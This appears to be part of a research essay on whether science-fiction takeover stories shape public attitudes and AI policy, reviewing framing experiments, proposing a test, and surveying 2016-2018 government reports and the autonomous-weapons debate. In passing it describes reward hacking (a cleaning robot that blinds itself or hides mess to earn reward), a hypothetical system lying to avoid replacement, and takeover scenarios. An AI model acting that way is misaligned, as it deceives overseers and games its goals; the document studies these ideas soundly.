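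A gap of 0.18 would appear if 18 in every 100 people answered one step less favourably, such as "neither support nor oppose" instead of "somewhat support", and the other 82 answered as before. Both groups still averaged between neutral and mildly supportive. A shift of that size might matter in a close vote, but it is far too small to turn the public against AI.

Neither sentence produced a significant difference from the definition alone. The experiment was not precise enough to show whether the alarming sentence made people more negative, the hopeful one made them more positive, or each had a small effect. People who read both sentences responded similarly to those who read neither.

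Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Some people saw none, some saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, and some saw two friendly-looking robots. The rest saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have recognised the film machines, or may not have known what to conclude from them. The result is some evidence against the fear that Terminator pictures in newspapers turn readers against AI. On a different subject, though, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues found in *A Clearer Picture* that images from news about war and conflict influenced opinion more than text did when people saw each alone.

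Pictures did matter in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside the speaker and the Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the alarming one beside the film villains. There is probably a real effect, but one smaller than this gap of 0.48. These were the top and bottom of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of that many groups. However, the overall test for combined effects was significant, and the text and picture matched in both extreme groups.

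The experiment could not show whether the pictures changed what people thought the danger was. A reader might support AI research as much as before but now believe that the danger is a machine that hates people.

### A few seconds against years of stories

Bingaman's participants read a sentence and answered immediately, whereas an American who was forty in 2020 had probably been seeing murderous computers on screen since childhood. Years of stories could have a much larger effect than one sentence if each story adds a little and its effect lasts. But each effect may fade within days, or the next cheerful article may cancel it. The data to check this may already exist, because 1,205 of Bingaman's participants answered the same three questions about six months later. Brewer and colleagues used those answers to study viewing habits.

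Earlier exposure is another difficulty, because nobody in the control groups was new to the subject. If a film had taught someone to fear AI at the age of twelve, seeing another picture of Skynet at forty would change their attitude very little. An experiment would then find almost no effect, even though the film had had one. This may have happened with the students in Obozintsev's study, since most of them already associated AI with a threat to humanity.

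Comparing science-fiction fans with other people accounts for years of viewing, but people who never watch the films also come across the Terminator in newspapers and conversation. If nearly everyone absorbs the same few ideas, fans and non-fans will give similar answers even if those ideas have strongly influenced both groups. The tiny correlation that Liang and Lee found therefore limits how much extra viewing could matter, but it is weaker evidence of how much the culture as a whole influences attitudes.

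Fiction can also change beliefs that researchers didn't expect it to change. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. They did not reduce trust in politics, although conventional wisdom had predicted they would. Someone who measured only trust would have concluded that the stories had no effect. Researchers who measure only support for AI could likewise miss a change in people's ideas about why a machine would do harm.

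### Experiments on newer AI

Experiments since the arrival of chatbots have been larger, but they have mostly varied the kind of harm or the tone of the message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments with 10,800 people, using headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulation, and that who delivered them mattered little.

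*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American communications research group, describes a pilot survey in which 250 people defined AI in their own words. Some described it as a sentient, autonomous being. Each person then read one of five short definitions. The two most effective definitions both described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that it lacks human awareness or consciousness. After reading one of these, people were less inclined to treat AI as conscious.

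A definition like this might make readers less likely to believe in ambitious machines, but it could also mislead them into thinking that a machine without feelings cannot work against its owners.

The institute's main experiments, with 7,867 adults, were about bias. The metaphors it had tried out in interviews included three obedient machines: an amplifier that distorts sound, a rigged game and a saw that cuts in the wrong place if someone sets it up badly. For discussion groups with 36 people in all, the institute wrote an explanation of health insurers' software that used past spending to judge who needed extra care. That measure was much like the badly chosen goal Obermeyer had found in American hospitals. The groups did not compare this explanation with a story about a machine that had some other motive.

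None of these experiments, before or after 2020, kept the harm the same and changed only the machine's reason for causing it.

### How to test the three accounts

The hypothetical hospital waiting list could be used for a direct test if all three versions described the same inconvenient appointments for frail patients, the same deaths and the same inquiry, and differed only in the inquiry's explanation. Otherwise, the ambitious machine's lies and locked doors would make its story more frightening for reasons other than its motive.

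| Version | Why the system sent the appointments | Would a more capable system do more harm? | Would promising never to replace it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | A programmer wrote a rule telling it to | No, it would apply the same rule sooner | No |
| Ambitious | It wanted good figures so that the managers would not replace it | Yes | Yes |
| Literal | It had discovered that they shortened the list, which was its assigned goal | Yes | No |

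The last two columns give the answers that people should choose if they understood the version they read. Each account has a different pair of answers, so the researchers could tell which account a reader had taken in without naming it. A fourth group would read an unrelated article and then a description of the deaths with no explanation. Their answers would show which account people come up with on their own.

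The researchers should first ask people to explain in their own words why the patients died, which would also show who had skipped the text. They could then ask people to divide 100 points of blame among the programmer, the managers, the supplier and the system, and to choose between remedies such as auditing the code, requiring an off switch or changing the target. If the three groups chose the same remedies, the machine's motive would matter less to public opinion than many AI researchers suppose, at least after one reading.

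If the effects were as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 725 people in each of four groups, or 2,900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when comparing the three versions with one another. It would need to start with about 4,700 people to allow for follow-up interviews, because Brewer and colleagues kept only 62% of their panel for six months. The researchers should also write matching stories about a bank or a power company, in case the results depend on some detail of the hospital. They should send some people a new story every week for two months to see whether the effects build up.

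A fifth group, starting with about 1,200 people, could read the literal version beside a picture of the Terminator. If many then said that a promise never to replace the system would have saved the patients, the picture would have changed their idea of the machine's motive, even though the text explained it correctly.

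## AI policy debates, 2014 to 2019

Politicians and government advisers began writing at length about AI in 2016, nearly two years after the best-known warnings from Musk and Hawking. On 12 October, the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), and the US National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the White House. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI that November. The European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots in February 2017, and a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018.

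A senator who mentions Skynet may only want to liven up a hearing, so the table lists three things separately: references to films, myths and famous warnings; the reasons officials gave for concern; and what they or their witnesses recommended.

| Text or event | Cultural reference | Main concerns | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee, 2016 | Hawking on science fiction; *Star Wars* in the press notice | Unpredictable systems, bias, liability, skills | A standing commission on AI, but no general regulation yet |
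| White House report, 2016 | Science fiction and the warnings of "industry leaders" | Safety, fairness, jobs | 23 measures, none of which mentions superintelligence |
| Senate hearing, 2016 | Skynet and Musk's demon | Foreign competition, a shortage of skilled people | Federal money for basic research |
| European Parliament, 2017 | Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, Asimov's laws | Who pays when a robot causes damage | A law on liability and a European robotics agency |
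| Lords committee, 2018 | Hollywood films and sensational reporting | Public trust, control of data, fairness | A code of five principles |

### Two reports on one day

The Commons committee started its inquiry because it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one. The committee heard 12 witnesses and received 67 written submissions. Near the start of its report, it quoted "Professor Stephen Hawking and others", including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, on the danger of dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The quotation appeared in a passage about whether machines would ever match human intelligence, which the committee discussed before turning to other topics.

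The committee's chapter on safety is about machines that people cannot fully predict or check. Witnesses explained that traditional software testing does not work for a system that keeps learning after release. The committee also mentioned DeepMind's research on interrupting programs, borrowing the BBC's phrase "kill switch" but describing the aim correctly. It cited an *Economist* article called "Frankenstein's paperclips" as its source on a Google photo app that had labelled black people as gorillas. The article's title alludes to an ambitious machine and to one that takes its instructions literally, but the labelling error involved neither.

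The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. It recommended a permanent commission to study the social, ethical and legal effects of AI and to advise on any regulation needed, including "limits to its progression". It did not explain that phrase, the only part of the recommendation that might refer to superintelligence. Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk had proposed a similar commission in their evidence.

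Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, said in its press notice that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*. The notice, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), was mainly about skills and the government's lack of a strategy. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* reported the same complaint under a more dramatic headline.

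The White House report includes versions of all three accounts of machine danger but does not compare them. A single paragraph covers the takeover story, in which superintelligent machines leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council did not say why machines would do this. It added that the scenario had long appeared in science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to such fears.

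The council then advised that these fears "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AI able to match people at all mental tasks was at least decades away. It also argued that near- to medium-term government policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund some research on the longer term.

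Twenty-five pages later, the council treated the machine that takes its goal literally as an engineering problem. It quoted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities had published that summer. The paper's main example is a cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward whenever it detects no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. The council didn't connect this robot with the superintelligent machines in its earlier paragraph, but a robot that blinds itself to earn a reward is a small, stoppable example of what Bostrom feared from a far more capable machine.

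The council also described as a misconception the simplest version of the obedient account, that complex algorithms "always do what their designers choose to have them do". It gave an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a program that detects false names on a website learns that unique first names are often invented. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that 9,900 honest users share 300 first names, while 100 honest users from a small ethnic minority have 90 different ones. At least 80 of the 100 have a unique name, so the program will flag their names as suspect. Its designers did not intend this result or write a rule about minorities.

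None of the council's 23 recommendations mentions superintelligence or human-level AI. Three recommendations on monitoring AI progress at home and abroad come closest. The council had asked researchers which milestones might show that human-level AI was approaching, and it wanted regular reports on them. Two others concern fairness in decisions about individuals, one concerns jobs, and one calls for a mature field of AI safety engineering. Most of the rest are about research, transport, training and the government's own use of AI.

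The White House had asked for the public's views that June and received 161 responses. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints extracts from some of them. MIRI works on the dangers of very advanced AI and picked extracts on that subject, so they don't show what most of the responses were about, but they do show that officials received the competing accounts. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI assumed a machine could acquire a will of its own. This argument addresses the story of Skynet but not the concern of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which asked for research on algorithms that find destructive solutions "by taking their objective very literally".

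The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that prominent people from other fields had promoted the idea in the popular media. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery blamed some of the public's fear of AI on news coverage that featured "celebrity non-experts".

The headline of *White House* (Mlot, 2016), a news story about the finished report, was that readers should not worry about killer robots. The story opened with the lesson from movies that AI created by a government is bad. The weapons chapter fills about two of the report's 40 or so pages. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, complained that the report understated AI's promise by comparing it to that of mobile computing. Hibbard suspected that the report's writers knew the comparison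 was too modest but did not want to alarm the public.

### Skynet in the Senate

Senator Ted Cruz opened the hearing of 30 November 2016 by discussing economic growth, medicine, self-driving cars and privacy, and he warned against giving up leadership in AI to China and Russia. He did not mention an AI takeover in his opening statement, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

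Later, during questions, Cruz asked how concerned people should be about AI, then rephrased the question as "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", according to Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, answered that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that nothing like Skynet was close to possible. He added that some basic questions already deserved attention, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

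Cruz also asked whether Musk was right that developers might be "summoning the demon". The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that the witnesses saw no imminent threat but agreed that it was time to think about such dangers. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called current systems "idiot savants". The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) quotes his explanation that they "are only able to search the space we prescribe really well". Such systems can still surprise their makers. The OpenAI boat that went in circles was also searching a space its makers had prescribed, and it found something there that they had not expected.

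The written evidence was more careful than the exchange about Skynet. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described "costly, unintended actions" by learning systems, attacks by malicious people and fears that systems might modify themselves, and treated all three as subjects for research. Horvitz's recommendations to government covered public money for research, then data, ethics guidelines, privacy and training. The witnesses as a group most often raised the need for federal investment in basic research, and would have done so without the demon image that prompted Cruz's question.

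In 2018, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The second half of the title comes from Spider-Man. The motto suits an obedient machine because it puts the responsibility on whoever holds the power. The hearing's charter also covered human-level AI.

### Frankenstein and Asimov in Strasbourg

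The European Parliament used more fiction than any of the others. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) begins with a list of imaginary creatures: Frankenstein's monster, the statue that comes to life in the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. Parliament used the list to illustrate a long-standing human fantasy of building intelligent machines, not as evidence that robots would rebel.

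The resolution also refers to the laws of robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Under these laws a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders unless they would cause such an injury, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Parliament said that the laws can't be translated into machine code and should therefore apply to the people who design, make and operate robots. This turned rules for an imaginary robot's conduct into duties for its makers, as the obedient account would require. Many of Asimov's stories are about robots that follow the laws faithfully with results nobody wanted, but Parliament didn't pursue that problem.

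The European Parliament's draft *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten people's ability to control what they had made, and perhaps the survival of the species. Members softened this warning before Parliament adopted the text. The adopted version still mentioned Frankenstein, but it dropped the explicit statement of existential risk and said only that AI might surpass human intelligence in the long term.

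Members of the European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, according to Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. They asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who must pay when a robot causes damage. They also wanted a European agency for robotics and AI, and a code of conduct for engineers, which advised designers to build in "kill switches".

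Parliament also asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The purpose was to make sure that victims received compensation. A robot would not need a mind to have this status, just as a company can owe money without one. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea, arguing that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted its supporters' view of robots. They may have been right about some supporters, but the wish to compensate victims is enough to explain the proposal. The Commission did not adopt it.

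The reference to Frankenstein stayed in, but according to *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, published by the Society for Computers and Law, the majority left out the concerns about employment that Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the report, had wanted to include. Delvaux blamed the centre-right and liberal groups. They opposed her economics, and nothing suggests that fear of monsters had distracted members from unemployment.

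### The House of Lords and the press

The Lords committee's report covered the media more fully than any of the earlier official reports. The committee wrote that AI in popular culture was far removed from the more complex and mundane reality, and that a non-specialist could be forgiven for imagining a humanlike robot, "with or without murderous intentions". Many witnesses from the AI industry and universities told the committee that Hollywood and inaccurate reporting had given the public an unduly negative view.

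The peers only partly accepted this complaint. They agreed that coverage was occasionally sensationalist, but they also called it extensive and important. They concluded that the government should build public trust and explain the risks, without interfering in how journalists reported on AI or trying to promote an entirely positive view. This is the one case in which officials turned their views on media portrayals into advice.

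The main proposal of the 2018 House of Lords report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* was a code of five principles. The first four concern the common good, fairness and intelligibility, privacy, and education. The fifth is that nobody should give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Someone thinking of the *Terminator* films could agree with it, and so could someone worried about a drone that follows its orders exactly, because it limits the power people may give a machine, whatever the machine's motive.

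### From famous warnings to government reports

Vassilis Galanos, a researcher in science and technology studies at the University of Edinburgh, studied how warnings about AI from people outside the field had entered official documents. In *Exploring Expanding Expertise* (2019), Galanos searched policy reports and online news from 2014 to 2018 for references to AI as an existential threat. The article draws on a branch of sociology that asks what entitles someone to speak as an expert. Galanos argued that Hawking, Musk and similar figures had extended authority earned in other fields to AI, that news outlets had repeated their statements, and that policymakers had then taken them up.

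Documents from 2016 suggest that famous people's warnings about AI got more attention than specialists' warnings. The Commons committee named Hawking but included Russell only as one of the "others". The White House report referred to industry leaders, and Cruz quoted Musk.

It is much harder to show that the warnings changed any decision. Galanos's method can show that a statement reached a document, but not what officials would have written without it. We can also learn little from a close reading of chosen reports about how many others ignored the warnings. The references in the 2016 texts all occur in background passages or questions, and the clearest official response was the White House's advice to let such concerns have little influence. The warnings may have persuaded officials earlier that AI deserved an inquiry at all, but politicians had other reasons to take an interest. When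 the Commons inquiry began in March 2016, DeepMind's Go program had just beaten one of the world's best players, and companies were investing heavily in AI.

Daniel Schiff, an American policy researcher, tried to measure the public's influence on Congress. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) uses about five million tweets about AI by the public and the messages of members of Congress from 2017 to the start of 2021. Software sorted the tweets and messages by whether they stressed the economy, international rivalry or ethics. Schiff then tested whether the public's tweets helped predict what politicians would say next, after accounting for what they had already said.

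More public discussion of AI tended to come before more discussion in Congress. When Schiff analyzed three subjects separately, this held only for the economy. People who tweeted about the ethics of AI had no detectable influence on what politicians said about that subject. The order of events is better evidence of influence than two trends rising together, but a news story could have prompted both discussions, reaching the public first and Congress a few days later. Twitter users also differ from the public as a whole, and none of the three subjects covered what goals people thought a machine would have.

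Stories can get a legislator's attention. In a later experiment, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislators' offices in the United States about AI policy. Emails that told a story drew about as much interest as emails that offered expert information. However, the stories were about economic competition and ethical harms, not machines like Skynet, and opening a link in an email does not show how a legislator would vote.

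### Autonomous weapons

If stories about dangerous machines changed policy anywhere, the most likely place is the debate over autonomous weapons. The weapons resemble a famous film robot, campaigners chose to call them "killer robots", and the demand for a treaty to ban them was simple enough for a headline.

Official concern began before the warnings of 2014. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which it must have drafted well before. The National Science and Technology Council explained that the directive neither prohibited nor encouraged weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but required senior officials to approve them before development and again before use. It was meant to prevent unintended attacks and to stop unauthorised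 people from gaining control of a weapon, a risk much like the one that worried Reagan's officials after *WarGames*, and it did not discuss machines with plans of their own.

Charli Carpenter's surveys found that the name "killer robots" made little difference to public opinion. She also studied the campaigners who used it, interviewing leading activists and attending their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She found that they were uneasy about science fiction. The name attracted journalists, but the journalists wanted to talk about the Terminator, while the activists wanted to talk about civilians and the laws of war. The activists also feared that diplomats would not take them seriously. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013 with a friendly-looking robot that asked people to support a ban.

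Carpenter could observe what campaigners said and did around science fiction, which is better evidence of its influence than a resemblance between a film and a policy. But her interviews relied on people's accounts of their own influences, and she had no similar campaign with a less dramatic name for comparison. The name "killer robots" may have put the subject on the diplomatic agenda sooner than "lethal autonomous weapons systems" would have.

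The killer-robots frame peaked in American AI coverage in 2015. An open letter on autonomous weapons, published that July, was largely free of science fiction. Its signatories predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", usable by anyone who held them and cheap enough for terrorists, dictators and warlords to buy.

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In it, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva that month, and it drew millions of views online. The film looks like a science-fiction thriller, but the danger it depicts comes from people using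 drones that do exactly what their users want.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped write the 2012 directive, argued in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the film was misleading. He thought governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones to kill civilians and that defences would follow. Russell and colleagues replied that cheap drones could overwhelm defences and that arms manufacturers were already moving in this direction. Neither argument depended on whether the drones had feelings.

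Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons, which the press called killer robots, at the UN in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Formal meetings of experts followed from 2017. By the end of 2019 about 30 countries supported a ban, but decisions there require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed to a new treaty. The governments did agree on 11 guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. Another is that policymakers should not "anthropomorphize" the technology, or think of it as having a mind.

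The definition of "autonomous" also had practical consequences. The British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under this definition, a missile that searches an area and picks its own target would not be autonomous, because it does not understand anybody's intentions. Britain could keep such a missile and still say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The Lords committee pointed out that most other governments used a less demanding definition and asked the ministry to change its own, but the ministry refused. No evidence suggests that the definition came from films, but it shows how rules written for machines with minds can fail to cover machines that only follow instructions.

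### Distraction or dismissal

Two complaints about takeover stories were common by 2016. In a *New York Times* article that June, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called worry about an existential threat "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI, such as biased software in policing and hiring. Some people who worried about superintelligence complained instead that takeover films made a serious risk look silly, which gave officials an excuse to ignore it.

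The official texts of these years show little sign that fear of Skynet drew attention away from bias, though Crawford's argument rightly assumes that policymakers' attention is limited. The Commons committee cited Crawford's article in its section on bias. The White House report made specific recommendations on fairness and none on superintelligence, and the White House followed it in December 2016 with a whole report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. At the Senate hearing, Cruz spent far more of his opening statement on growth and foreign competition than on any danger, so if anything drew attention away from bias and unemployment there, it was probably the race with China.

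Some people also worked on both kinds of problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Bostrom's institute, gave the Commons committee evidence about opaque algorithms and the privacy of medical records. Crawford may still have been right about distraction in newspapers, at conferences or in the donations of rich technologists, since the official reports can't show whether it happened there. In later experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in the public's concerns, but they didn't test officials.

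The second complaint has somewhat more support in the texts. The White House report mentioned science fiction immediately before setting long-term fears aside. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had told the White House that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". This comparison let the center dismiss the scenarios without discussing whether a capable machine might pursue a badly stated goal.

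Still, officials had a respectable reason for giving the subject little weight. The experts they consulted mostly told them that human-level AI was decades away, and the AAAI said that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The council could have written the same advice on the same grounds if nobody had ever made a *Terminator* film. The films may have done more to separate the two halves of its report. An official who thought that the long-term danger was a machine becoming conscious and turning hostile had no reason to connect it with a cleaning robot that hides the dirt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had encouraged this separation by leaving out extreme scenarios, which probably helped it to get a hearing.

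The council also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, but this held only while the policies under discussion were research, monitoring and better engineering. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. AI had changed enormously in those ten years, so the bill does not show that old films or warnings finally had an effect. But a ban would be a serious mistake if the fears were unfounded and might be essential if they were not, so its supporters and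 opponents cannot leave open whether the fears are justified, as the White House did in 2016.
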